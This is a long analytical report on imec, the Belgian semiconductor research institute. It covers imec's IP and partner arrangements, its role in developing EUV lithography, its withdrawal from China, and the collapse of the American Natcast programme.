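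Neither form of shared research gives a company ownership of all the results. To get that, the company must pay for the whole project under a separate agreement, according to imec's *FAQ about intellectual property rights*. Even then, it does not normally own imec's background IP.

### Why imec keeps rights and avoids lawsuits

Imec earns little from selling or licensing its inventions directly. Leten and colleagues put this income at 1 to 2 percent of revenue, which would have been €3 million to €6 million in 2011. Its IP is worth more in new programmes, because foreground IP from one programme becomes background IP for the next, and companies pay entrance fees partly for access to that background IP.

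Each programme can make the next one more attractive if imec keeps the right to reuse the results, so imec wants rights to most of the foreground IP even when it contributed little. It transfers a technology to outside companies mainly when the market has caught up or new programmes no longer need it, and it protects existing partners' rights in the process. If no outside company wants the technology, imec may create a spin-off, as it did with EpiGaN, which uses gallium nitride for power electronics.

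This policy favours imec over its partners in one respect, because they pay for research that later helps imec recruit their competitors. But partners also benefit from research that earlier partners paid for. The policy seems fairest to companies that stay for several programmes and can use the accumulated knowledge each time.

Patent lawsuits would threaten imec's relationships with its partners. If a chipmaker that co-owns a patent with imec sued another partner for infringement and imec joined the lawsuit, imec would be suing one customer on behalf of another. Imec's contracts therefore require co-owners to seek an agreement with the suspected infringer before going to court. If that fails and the co-owner sues, imec usually takes no active part. It pays none of the costs and receives none of the proceeds.

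These terms keep imec out of most disputes but do not prevent partners from suing one another. Licences offer more protection, since a company with a licence to a result can use it without infringing the patent. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck describe one aim of imec's policy as avoiding "IP blocking", in which one company uses its patents to stop another from applying a technology. A company could still do this with a patent it obtained elsewhere, because imec's contracts can license only rights that imec or its partners have agreed to bring in.

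The policy also aims to let researchers publish. Publication helps imec attract doctoral students and professors, but a company may want to file a patent first or keep a manufacturing method secret. The 3D programme still produced 74 papers despite the partners' secrecy.

### Core partners

A company can join one imec affiliation programme without joining the others, whereas Sematech's members had to commit to its whole programme. Imec offers core partner status to firms that want broader access.

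In October 2003 Infineon, Intel, Philips, Samsung and STMicroelectronics became core partners in imec's research on chips of the 45 nm generation and beyond, two to three generations ahead of the most advanced chips then in production. Semiconductor Digest's *Big chip makers join IMEC research platform* lists seven programmes, covering new transistor materials, circuit printing, wafer cleaning, and wiring insulated with low-k materials. These problems affect one another. For instance, a new insulating material is of little use if the cleaning process damages it.

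Cooke reported in *Companies collaborate to make 45nm* that core partners had access to all the programmes and saw important results early. They also received favourable IP terms and more influence over how imec steered and carried out the research. Intel had already worked with imec for many years. Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy, said the company was now confident that it would get the most value by becoming a core partner.

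Imec wanted eight to ten core partners and had seven by May 2004, after Matsushita and Texas Instruments joined the original five. Texas Instruments had previously taken part in many of the programmes without being a core partner. Laser Focus World reported in *IMEC clusters suppliers around sub-45nm research* that ten equipment suppliers then agreed to provide advanced machines and work with imec on the research. The chipmakers' commitment probably helped to attract them, because toolmakers want their future customers to try new machines.

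Other companies could still join a single programme. In 2004 imec launched one on immersion lithography, which prints finer patterns by putting liquid between the lens and the wafer. The core partners committed first, and NEC and Sony then joined this programme separately. Within a few months it had more than thirty participants, according to ASML's *IMEC unites more than 30 major players* (2004). Imec could also add subjects to the platform, as it did with a programme on analogue and radio circuits described in *IMEC launches industrial affiliation program to develop RF-CMOS for the 45nm era* (2005).

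The core partnership has lasted, although its members have changed. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, signed a first agreement with imec in 2022 and later became a core partner. Clarke, in *Japan's 2nm hope Rapidus, joins IMEC's 'Core' research program*, named ten others, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries, which compete with Rapidus to make chips for other companies. Clarke dates the core partner programme to 2005, two years after the first group joined, so imec may have formalised it later.

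Core partner status makes imec look more like a members' consortium. Core partners do not govern the institute, but they pay for more of its research and have more say in it than other companies. Equal treatment at imec therefore means that rivals can buy similar rights on similar terms, though a small company that joins one programme will have less influence than Intel.

### When partners want work closer to the market

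Shared research becomes harder as a technology approaches production. Cooke noted that imec left the development of complete 45 nm manufacturing processes to the chipmakers and their own alliances. Yet Philips, a core partner, had a separate agreement with imec to work on a 45 nm process, and Cooke expected results from the shared programmes to feed into it.

In a 2012 presentation, imec proposed that companies share IP on technologies many of them need, where development is costly and moves quickly, but not on each company's core business. The boundary between the two can shift during a programme. Imec's current page on *3D integration* describes some of the technologies under study as close to production and others as much further away.

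Leten and colleagues expected this problem to grow. For decades the industry had concentrated on making transistors smaller, and companies could use a common technical plan to see what they would need several years ahead. Imec was now also working on chips with added functions, whose markets changed faster and were harder to predict. Leten and colleagues therefore expected partners to want more practical work with quicker results, accepting less R1 and asking for more R1* or R2.

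Too much private work would weaken imec's way of starting new programmes. R2 brings in fees, but imec cannot reuse the results. R1* is less restrictive, although imec cannot offer everything in it to every partner. If both grew at the expense of R1, imec could remain busy and well funded while accumulating less knowledge for future partners. Leten and colleagues concluded that imec would have to find a new balance between the IP it keeps in common and the private research it does for each partner.

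The shift to more specialised chips could also create demand for imec's help, because it involves more small companies, few of which can organise a joint programme themselves. Leten and colleagues thought such firms would need an institute to coordinate their research. But small firms may find the fees harder to afford, and their needs may have less in common than those of large chipmakers.

Imec also hoped to use its contracts in the life sciences, where it lacked much of the expertise it needed. It planned to work with a second institute that would have its own partners, including hospitals and pharmaceutical companies. Each institute would own the research done on its premises, but they would share ownership when one contributed to work at the other's site. Each could pass on rights to its own partners. The plan assumed that the two groups of partners would not have seriously conflicting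 businesses, which might be hard to guarantee if both groups wanted to sell the same medical device.

In its latest account of its work, for 2025, imec still separates general precompetitive research, which is shared, from development tailored to one company. It says the tailored work came after the affiliation programmes. Imec had more than six hundred collaborations, but that figure does not show how much of the work is shared, and it could rise even as imec moved towards private contracts.

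## Extreme ultraviolet lithography at imec

When imec turned forty in January 2024, it named the two decisions that had shaped it most, according to Lu's *Imec celebrates its 40th anniversary in an era of chip nationalism*. They were to build a cleanroom for 300 mm wafers and to start research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which chipmakers now use to print their most advanced chips. Volume production with EUV first began thirteen years after a prototype machine arrived in Leuven.

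### Why a machine was not enough

Lithography works rather like developing a photograph. A machine called a scanner projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The light changes the resist, a chemical bath removes part of it, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times to build one chip.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The approximate limit, from CXRO's *EUV Lithography Science*, is

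*w* ≈ 0.25 × *λ* / *NA*.

Here *w* is half the distance from one printed line to the next (the half-pitch), *λ* is the wavelength, and *NA* is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the most advanced scanners before it. The limit is about 10 nm at an aperture of 0.33, the standard for EUV production, and about 6 nm at 0.55, the aperture of the newest "high-NA" scanners. Real scanners print slightly wider lines.

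According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a scanner produces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by using lasers to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum and reflects off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. ASML, which makes the scanners, estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

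A scanner is useless without suitable masks, resists, equipment to coat and develop the resists, and instruments to measure the result. A flaw in a mask can reappear on every chip, and a resist that needs too much light slows the whole factory. Improving one part can also cause problems in others. Imec's *High-NA EUVL* reports that a different layer beneath the resist could give clearer microscope images of the pattern. But the new layer also affected how the pattern transferred to the wafer, so imec's engineers had to adjust the etching, which in turn required better measurement. ASML could not solve such problems alone, because it made neither resists nor etching machines.

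### Resist tests before the scanner

EUV research began without imec. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986 to a skeptical audience. American national laboratories then took up the idea. When the US government stopped funding their work, Intel led a group of companies that committed $250 million to continue it. They founded EUV LLC, a members' consortium, in 1997, and IBM, AMD, Micron and others eventually joined. The US government kept out the Japanese toolmakers Nikon and Canon but allowed ASML to join in 1999, on conditions. EUV LLC built the first complete prototype, while ASML ran a European project with the German optics company Zeiss. VerWey does not list imec as a participant in either effort.

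Imec's contribution started with resists. Before a full scanner was available, imec ran EUV tests at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and worked with six resist makers, according to Shivakumar. The institute used interference lithography, in which beams of light cross to form evenly spaced stripes. This method needs no mask and cannot print a circuit, but it shows how fine a line a resist can hold.

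A European project called ExCITe tested resists at imec. CATRENE's *Project Result T406* reports that the resists, not the exposure equipment, limited the resolution. Goethals, Jonckheere and colleagues (2007) reported in *EUV lithography program at IMEC* that some resists could resolve a half-pitch of 25 nm by early 2007.

### From the prototype to volume production

In August 2006 ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes, which it called Alpha Demo Tools, one to imec and the other to a college of the State University of New York at Albany (ASML, 2006). The two centres argued over which was first, according to DSPE (2006), a Dutch society for precision engineering. Shivakumar writes that engineers from ASML and Albany created the prototype together. However, ASML described Albany as a customer, and DSPE lists Zeiss, several Philips companies and the Dutch research organisation TNO as development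 partners, but not Albany. About 250 people worked on the project at its peak.

More than 30 companies were then partners in imec's lithography programme. They included nine large chipmakers, among them Intel, Samsung, TSMC and Micron, according to *IMEC installing world's first 'extreme' UV process tool* (2006). The programme also covered immersion lithography and double patterning, which splits a fine pattern between two exposures, so a chipmaker that doubted EUV could still get useful results from its fees.

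Imec divided its EUV research into three projects, on resists, masks and the prototype. Goethals and colleagues worked with suppliers to have masks ready in time for the scanner and simulated which mask defects would show up on a wafer. They also looked for ways to correct the stray light and shadows that distort EUV patterns.

TSMC, a core partner since 2005, sent a researcher to Leuven in 2006 to work with the prototype and prepare EUV for volume production. The researcher must have had to wait, because the machine was still in the final phase of installation in March 2007. In 2008 Albany used its own prototype to make the world's first EUV test chips. ASML (2008) said its planned production scanner, for which it had five orders, drew on experience at both centres.

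The light source then delayed the technology. A weak source lengthens each exposure, and a chipmaker cannot recover the price of a scanner that processes too few wafers. ASML shipped its first pre-production scanner to Samsung in 2010, and imec installed one in 2011. Kurt Ronse, imec's director of lithography, told Semiconductor Digest (2011) that source power was "still a major concern", although he thought resists were nearly ready.

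In 2012 ASML sold a 23 percent stake to Intel, TSMC and Samsung to pay for further development. It also agreed to buy Cymer, which made light sources, for $2.5 billion. ASML's engineers then worked with TSMC's until they could process 500 wafers a day for a month, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). TSMC, which had ordered a development scanner for delivery in 2013, began volume production with EUV in 2019. Intel had paid for EUV research since 1992 but did not use it in production until 2023.

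### What each company wanted, and what it wanted hidden

ASML needed imec's production line for tests because no chipmaker would take on such a large and risky project so early. It also used imec to show the prototype to possible customers. But ASML and its suppliers had good reason to keep the machine's design secret. VerWey found relatively few publications on the light source, even though it was the hardest problem, and suggests that the developers kept their methods as trade secrets.

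Chipmakers wanted to learn whether EUV would work before buying a scanner, which cost $120 million by 2010. They could share findings about resists and mask defects without giving away their chip designs or complete manufacturing recipes. They probably also wanted to hide when they planned to adopt EUV and for which products.

Resist makers needed access to a machine they would never buy, since they sell chemicals rather than chips. They also wanted to keep their formulas from rivals, and imec's contracts can restrict data on a supplier's product, as in the low-k programme. For instance, the American start-up Inpria brought a new metal-oxide resist to imec. Imec, Inpria and Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for coating wafers with resist, moved the process from the laboratory to standard factory equipment and an ASML scanner.

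Tokyo Electron also developed EUV coating equipment with imec. I-Connect007's *Imec, Tokyo Electron Extend Partnership to Accelerate the Development of Beyond-2nm Nodes* reports that the two partners credit the equipment's low defect rate with helping to bring EUV into production. This claim is more specific than most about imec's role, but it comes from the organisations that did the work.

Imec was closer to some suppliers than to others. It formed a joint venture with JSR, a Japanese resist maker, to manufacture EUV resists and check their quality. JSR's *EUV Resist Manufacturing Facility completed* (2017) presents the venture as a shared platform that works with partners across the industry. JSR's competitors still had reason to be wary, because imec now had a commercial interest in one resist maker while it worked with several. As part-owner of a resist factory, imec also came close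 to competing with its own partners.

### High-NA lithography

Imec followed a similar sequence for the high-NA scanners. In 2021, before a prototype scanner was available, it used interference lithography to print lines that repeated every 20 nm in Inpria's resist, according to *Imec demonstrates 20nm pitch line space resist imaging*. In June 2024, imec and ASML opened a joint high-NA laboratory in Veldhoven, where ASML is based. Customers and suppliers could develop processes there while they waited for their own machines, as ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, explained in I-Connect007.

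Imec produced its first logic and memory structures with high-NA lithography in 2024. In 2025 imec reported that a single exposure could pattern a chip's fine wiring, whether the wires were made by filling trenches with metal or by etching lines out of a metal layer. In 2026 imec and its material suppliers adapted the established type of resist to print lines that repeat every 22 nm, so factories may be able to keep using a material they already know. In May, imec (2026) presented the first quantum-dot qubit made with a high-NA scanner; such qubits are a basic component of some quantum computers. Imec itself reported all of these demonstrations, and they give little evidence of how many good chips a factory would get from each wafer.

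A newer high-NA scanner, the EXE:5200, arrived in Leuven in March 2026, with support from the European Union and the Flemish and Dutch governments. Imec expected to finish qualifying it by the end of the year. In Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec receives 'the world's most advanced' High NA EUV system*, Van den hove promised partners the "earliest and most comprehensive access to this technology". TrendForce's *imec Secures ASML's Most Advanced EXE:5200 High-NA EUV for Sub-2nm* (2026) reported that Intel, SK hynix and Samsung already had scanners of the same generation, so the promise of earliest access may be true only for material suppliers and smaller companies.

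Intel went ahead of imec with this technology. It installed the first commercial high-NA system in 2024 and had processed more than a million wafers by September 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel Foundry and ASML Collaborate to Accelerate Industry Readiness*. That total includes wafers used for machine tests and research as well as production. Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026) puts Intel's share at about three quarters of all high-NA wafers, which leaves roughly a third of a million for everyone else, including imec.

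Intel was also the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with high-NA lithography, which ASML confirmed in July 2026 (Chen, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*). By September, four customers were running a total of ten systems. Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost.

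### How much did imec matter?

Shivakumar calls imec's role in EUV "crucial". Some of the praise for imec comes from people with a stake in it. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, told The Japan Times that Europe had "two jewels", ASML and imec, but Intel was a core partner. Van den hove summed up the division of work for CSIS as "ASML focuses on the machine. We develop the process." That leaves out process work by chipmakers and by other research centres. The main contributions were:

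| Organisation | Main part in EUV |
|---|---|
| ASML | Designed and assembled the scanners |
| Zeiss | Developed and made the mirrors |
| Cymer and Trumpf | Developed the light source and its laser with ASML |
| Intel | Led EUV LLC and committed $4 billion to ASML in 2012 |
| IBM | Worked on X-ray lithography, a rival method, and later joined EUV LLC |
| Albany | Ran the other 2006 prototype and made the first test chips |
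| Imec | Tested resists, masks and successive scanners, and developed processes with chipmakers and suppliers |

Works in Progress, which has no evident stake in imec, gives it more credit than VerWey does. The magazine calls imec one of two projects essential to ASML's success, along with EUV LLC, and reports that seeing the machine at imec led TSMC to develop EUV with ASML. TSMC may well have done so anyway, because it already had ties to ASML. Philips, ASML's former parent, had owned 27.5 percent of TSMC, and a TSMC researcher had persuaded ASML to pursue immersion lithography.

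The companies' decisions are better evidence of imec's value than their praise. ASML sent imec one of only two prototypes, though it could have kept the machine or sent it to a chipmaker. Nine competing chipmakers were paying for imec's lithography research at the time, and they must have expected to learn something there that they could not learn as cheaply on their own.

VerWey says little about imec except that it was a recipient of the 2006 prototype. This is only weak evidence against imec's importance, because he concentrates on the earlier research community and covers the years after 2010 briefly. He does show that EUV had many sources of money and expertise. Works in Progress cites estimates that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014. Imec's total revenue in 2011 was €300 million, so it can have paid for only a small part of that.

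EUV would probably have reached production without imec. The light source was the last major technical obstacle, and ASML, Cymer and Trumpf overcame it. A delay of a year or two in resists while they were working on it might not have postponed production.

Other groups were working on resists and masks. CXRO, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has studied EUV imaging and resists for more than twenty years. After EUV LLC closed, the American consortium Sematech supported the production of resists and blank masks. Two Sematech researchers, Kemp and Wurm (2006), warned in *EUV lithography* that light sources, masks, optics and resists all still needed significant work. Albany NanoTech could have taken on some of imec's role. IBM, AMD, Infineon and Tokyo Electron were already working there on an early ASML immersion scanner in 2004, according to ASML's *Albany NanoTech pioneers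 193 nm immersion lithography R&D* (2004).

Without imec, Albany might have been the only shared centre with a full-field ASML scanner until at least 2010. Suppliers would have had less time on the machine, and chipmakers would have had to repeat more of one another's tests. Imec therefore probably affected how quickly and widely companies could adopt EUV more than whether the technology would work. Its role seems to have been important, but the evidence is not strong enough to call it crucial. The length of the delay without imec cannot be estimated from the histories.

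### Why rivals could share this work

The cost of the equipment gave companies a strong reason to share it. In 2001 toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV scanner, but the first pre-production machine cost $120 million in 2010, and a high-NA scanner costs about $400 million. A company that joined imec's programme could study the technology before buying a scanner. The reason to share weakens once a chipmaker is confident enough to buy its own machine, as Intel did with high-NA. It remains strong for resist makers, which need a scanner for tests but would never use one to make chips.

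ASML also gained when any of its customers succeeded. A better resist or mask made its scanners more useful to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, so ASML had little reason to favour one chipmaker. Imec also avoided the conflict between suppliers that it had faced in the low-k programme, because it worked with one toolmaker.

That choice made imec neutral between chipmakers but not between scanner makers. Canon was developing a rival EUV machine until 2009, and Nikon until 2011. Nikon had planned to send its first two machines to Intel and the Japanese consortium Selete, while imec's programme used ASML's. ASML later became the only maker of EUV scanners, which removed the problem of favouritism but left every chipmaker dependent on one supplier.

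A common plan let companies start work long before they had products to protect, although its dates were badly wrong. In the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new lithography method by 2005. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates. In 2006 Van den hove still expected EUV to be ready for chips with a half-pitch of 32 nm, but improvements to older scanners let the industry go well below that size without it. Imec's programme also included work on those older scanners, so its partners did not have to wait for EUV to benefit.

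Imec's roadmap still extends far ahead, to a "0.3 nm" generation in 2038, Shilov (2026) reported in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Generation names like this no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. Companies have few firm product plans to hide that far ahead, and suppliers have time to develop materials and machines. EUV arrived fourteen years later than the industry had planned, so partners would be unwise to rely on the 2038 date.

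## Dependence on governments: imec and China, and Natcast in the United States

Imec's partners join and leave through separate contracts, so the institute can survive losing any one of them, but governments can do more harm. American export controls on China led imec to give up nearly all its work with Chinese companies. In the United States, the Commerce Department took back the funding of Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national centre for chip research, and Natcast closed less than two years after it started.

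### Imec's withdrawal from China

Imec used to seek business in China. According to The Japan Times, it joined Huawei and Qualcomm in helping SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, set up a research and development company. China's premier, Li Keqiang, visited imec in October 2018 and spoke of "vast business opportunities", according to the Chinese government's account. Within eight months, the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its entity list, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. Further controls on China's access to chip technology followed.

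By 2021 imec had fewer than five people in China and did no research there, although it still took part in a scholarship scheme for Chinese postdoctoral researchers. In March 2024 Van den hove told CSIS that imec had completely changed its strategy to comply with American export rules, even though European rules were more permissive. By 2025 it worked with Chinese organisations only on "non-critical" technologies and was "winding them down at a very high speed", he said in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

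Van den hove described this compliance as voluntary. European law may not have required it, but imec had little choice commercially. American partners such as Intel, Micron and Applied Materials have to obey the controls, and they would probably have kept their newest machines and processes out of a laboratory where Huawei's engineers worked. Imec would also have had to withhold many shared results from Chinese partners, who would have had little reason to pay without them. CEPA adds that imec was under pressure from Brussels as well as Washington.

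De Decker and Loiseau, in their brief for the Egmont Institute, write that Belgian policymakers had no say in the decision. They cite Van den hove's CSIS interview, but he did not discuss the Belgian government's role, so they seem to have inferred this from his word "voluntary". If they are right, the managers of a publicly supported institute settled a question of foreign policy by themselves. De Decker and Loiseau want the European Union to agree on a common policy for chip exports before the conflict between the United States and China harms Belgium further.

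Governments also worry about spying. In 2018 the Flemish newspaper *De Tijd* reported that Belgian authorities had deported a Chinese researcher at imec on suspicion of espionage. Van den hove confirmed the report but said it had happened some time earlier, and CEPA dates the events to around 2015. That was before the American controls, and probably while imec was still looking for Chinese business. The published accounts mention no conviction and do not specify what the researcher might have taken.

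Van den hove said imec had had other breaches of its code of conduct, involving people from more than one country. Imec's staff have about a hundred nationalities, and engineers from rival companies work beside them. Ending contracts with Chinese firms therefore removes only part of the risk that someone will take secrets from the laboratory.

### Neutrality within an alliance

Van den hove still called imec the "Switzerland of semiconductors" in the interview where he explained its withdrawal from China. He addressed the apparent contradiction by saying that political tensions had made it "impossible to work with everybody". He said imec's key partners were in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and he recommended cooperation "among like-minded partners", so in practice imec is neutral between companies from friendly countries.

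That is still valuable to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which compete fiercely and all belong to the permitted group. But it does not help SMIC, which competes with TSMC and Samsung to make chips for other companies and cannot join their shared research. When imec excludes firms for political reasons, it also gives their competitors an advantage.

The withdrawal does not seem to have harmed imec much. Van den hove said in 2021 that political tensions had not affected imec's research capacity, and its income has grown considerably since then. Imec concentrates on the most advanced chips, and the companies it needed most for that work were outside China. An institute would face a harder choice if a conflict divided its largest partners, as could happen to an AI safety institute that wanted to work with both American and Chinese developers.

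Governments could also change which firms are allowed to work with imec. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, calls imec a "powerful weapon" that could help Europe defend its interests against the Trump administration as well as China. If European governments used imec in that way, imec could lose money and equipment from some of its most important partners. American firms would also have reason to doubt that their access would survive the next trade dispute.

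Van den hove has argued for the opposite policy. He told CSIS that American and European subsidies could slow the industry down if each region tried to do everything itself and keep it under local control. Laboratories would repeat one another's work, and costs would rise. He has a clear interest in this argument, since imec would remain the main centre for early chip research if regions specialised. But the high cost of EUV equipment partly supports his concern about duplication.

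### Imec's sites in other countries

Other governments have tried to bring part of imec to their own countries. In November 2026 imec announced a research team at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, with backing from Japan's economy ministry. Evertiq's *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido* (2026) reports that the team should grow to about 15 people over five years. It will work on photonics, which uses light to carry data, and on putting optical parts into the same package as a chip.

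Imec expects this research to help companies including Rapidus, the core partner that Japan hopes will revive its advanced chip manufacturing. The Japanese government is therefore supporting work at imec that may benefit a national champion. Rapidus's competitors may not be disadvantaged, because the Hokkaido team will be part of imec's worldwide research and work closely with Leuven. The effect on them will depend largely on which partners' contracts cover the results.

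The day after Evertiq's report, imec opened an office and laboratory in Espoo, Finland, in Nokia's former headquarters. The Brussels Times' *Leuven-based research center opens facility in Finland* (2026) reports that 15 people currently work there. They will design optical components in Espoo, send the designs to Leuven for production and test the finished wafers in Finland. The Flemish minister-president and Finland's economy minister attended the opening, but the article does not mention Finnish public funding.

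Governments have regional aims for these sites too. In October 2024, Belgium and Spain announced plans for an imec laboratory in Málaga to develop talent in southern Europe. CEPA reported in 2025 that it was due to open in 2029. In the United States, imec already had a team in California working on chip design and access to technology for start-ups. It also had projects on superconducting materials in Florida, new chip materials in Indiana and automotive chips in Michigan.

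The teams in Hokkaido and Espoo are tiny compared with the roughly 7,000 people who work at imec, and the Finnish team depends on the production line in Leuven. By hosting such a team, a government can gain trained engineers and closer links with imec without paying for a complete pilot line. But it has limited power over imec, which could lose a team of 15 without serious damage. A government that wanted its own centre would have to spend far more, as the United States planned to do.

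### How Natcast was meant to work

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American chip factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. American law also required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), run as a consortium of companies and public bodies. In CHIPS for America's *A Vision and Strategy for the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC)* (2023), the department said it wanted a new, independent nonprofit to operate the centre.

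According to the centre's consortium agreement, published by the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department sought nominations for a selection committee, which chose a board. The board's members, who came from the chip industry and universities, registered the operator as a nonprofit in October 2023. The operator was to have the "requisite neutrality" and the expertise to run the centre.

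On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast worth up to $7.4 billion. Up to $6.3 billion of this was for operating the NSTC, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*. Most of the rest was for research on packaging, which connects chips to one another and protects them.

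Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Paying members would have been able to use its equipment, apply for funding and join shared research. The members had not chosen Natcast's first board, so its governance was closer to that of a neutral institute than to that of a members' consortium.

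It planned three facilities:

- a centre for EUV research in Albany, New York, with up to $825 million in initial funding
- a facility for chip design and collaboration in California
- a facility for prototypes and packaging in Arizona, in partnership with Arizona State University

At Albany, members were to have access to standard EUV technology in 2025 and high-NA in 2026.

Accounts differ on how independent Natcast was. The Justice Department later wrote that Natcast had "great autonomy" over its spending, although the Commerce Department had a role in approving certain projects. For *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it for the government. A former board member complained that the Commerce Department could veto every programme. Another source said officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations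 had wanted more control.

### What advisers wanted to copy from imec

Imec inspired some of Natcast's planners. In rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, written before Natcast lost its money, Brady Helwig and Arrian Ebrahimi called imec the closest example of the structure the NSTC needed. They emphasised that Flanders had supplied more than half of imec's funding in its first decade, and they asked Congress to fund the NSTC for another five years after the original money ran out in 2027.

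They also warned against relying on membership fees, which they thought would turn the NSTC into "an outsourced research service for industry". They proposed first building prototyping facilities that companies and universities could not provide alone, which would give firms a reason to contribute later. Imec's history supports this order, although imec charges substantial fees for its programmes.

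A former member of the government's advisory committee told Zhang that the NSTC would eventually have to support itself without public money, though imec still had a large government grant after forty years. If American officials took imec's growing fees as evidence that it would one day no longer need the grant, they misunderstood how imec pays for early research.

Imec also showed the benefits of a central site. Van den hove told CSIS that imec had invested more than $5 billion in its pilot line and ran it as a single facility. Engineers there can test a new material on the same line as the latest machines. Natcast's plan placed EUV research and prototyping more than 3,000 kilometres apart, which might have made such tests harder to organise.

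Van den hove advised the United States against starting with an empty site. He thought Albany could work on technology two or three generations ahead of production, while imec looked three or four generations ahead. The two could examine different options for the same manufacturing step. Natcast followed part of this advice when it chose Albany for EUV research. Van den hove had an interest in the advice, since imec was already discussing cooperation with Albany and hoped for a role in the American programme.

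Helwig and Ebrahimi also thought the NSTC moved too slowly and relied too much on industry consensus, and they wanted programme managers to have more freedom to choose ambitious projects. Still, they recommended reforming the NSTC because starting again would waste time.

### Why the Commerce Department withdrew the money

Delays began as soon as the Trump administration took office, according to Zhang's sources. The Commerce Department did not approve Natcast's research agenda, new awards, investment fund or plans for its three facilities. On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the department would not honour the agreement.

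His main reason was that the Government Corporation Control Act allows an agency to create a corporation to act on its behalf only if another law specifically authorises it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) sets out the Justice Department's argument in three steps.

First, the CHIPS Act required the commerce secretary to establish a research centre, the NSTC, but did not mention a corporation to run it. The same law explicitly required the energy secretary to create a nonprofit foundation, so Congress could have done the same for the NSTC. Second, the Commerce Department had established Natcast even though private citizens filed the papers. It had given them a guidebook with a ready-made certificate of incorporation, bylaws and internal policies, and paid for their legal advice. Third, Natcast was acting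 as an agency because it carried out the department's duties with public money.

The opinion is advice within the executive branch, not a court ruling. The Office of Legal Counsel had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, but decided in 2025 that its earlier reasoning was wrong. It gave the Commerce Department its new advice orally five days before Lutnick's letter and published the full argument afterwards.

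The office also noted that the department might break the same law in another way if it kept significant control over Natcast, but might unconstitutionally hand government powers to a private organisation if it gave up control. Independence from government might therefore have made Natcast more attractive to companies but harder to defend in court. Congress could have removed much of the doubt by creating the institute by name, as it had done with foundations for medical and agricultural research.

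Lutnick also accused the Biden administration of giving power and money to its own people. A Department of Commerce press release quoted him calling Natcast a "slush fund" for "Biden loyalists". Most of Natcast's executives had worked for the department or sat on a committee that advised it. Lutnick's letter said the same of "many" trustees, but the press release said only "a few". Some overlap was likely, because the committee was made up of the kind of chip experts Natcast needed.

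Lutnick also objected to the agreement's terms. They required the department to pay every year and when Natcast reached certain milestones, and they left out the usual clause that lets the government end a contract whenever it chooses. He saw this as an attempt to "tie future administrations' hands". Natcast's supporters favored the terms largely because they would protect long-term research from annual changes in government funding.

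Natcast did not respond to Manufacturing Dive's requests for comment, so its side of the dispute comes mainly from Zhang's anonymous sources. Two former officials thought Lutnick wanted to spend the money on product development at private companies in exchange for shares. Another said that companies had invested years in Natcast "only to have it go away" and that many would not take part in a replacement. These sources had helped to create or run Natcast and had reason to defend it.

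GAO's findings suggest that the reasons included a change of policy as well as the legal problem. Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed the NSTC to match the administration's priorities. They gave the same reason for ending a $285 million award in December 2025 to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an existing nonprofit that was setting up an institute for computer models of chip factories. That award had the usual clause allowing the government to end it at will. Natcast's contract terms were stronger, but they did not protect it from the change of policy either.

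Natcast laid off its employees and ceased operations in September 2025. The department recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for leases and other costs. GAO estimated that the change also wasted at least two years of planning.

### The American programme in late 2026

The NSTC still formally exists. Under NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), an office of the Commerce Department runs it directly. Its members are federal agencies, recipients of the office's awards and organisations that the office invites. The charter does not commit the department to spend anything, and one official can change the charter after notifying the members.

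In May 2026 Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had not yet discussed the centre with the Departments of Defense or Energy or the National Science Foundation, all of which the charter lists as members. GAO concluded in August that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one. By then it had cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards and spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion that Congress had provided.

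Most new money is going to individual companies. The department invited proposals for at least $10 million each and encouraged applicants to offer the government a financial return. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) then widened the scheme to include direct government investments in companies. By mid-July the department had awarded $900 million to three firms:

- $500 million to SandboxAQ, which will use AI to develop chip materials
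- $250 million to I-Pulse, for chips that can work in harsh conditions
- $150 million to xLight, for a new EUV light source

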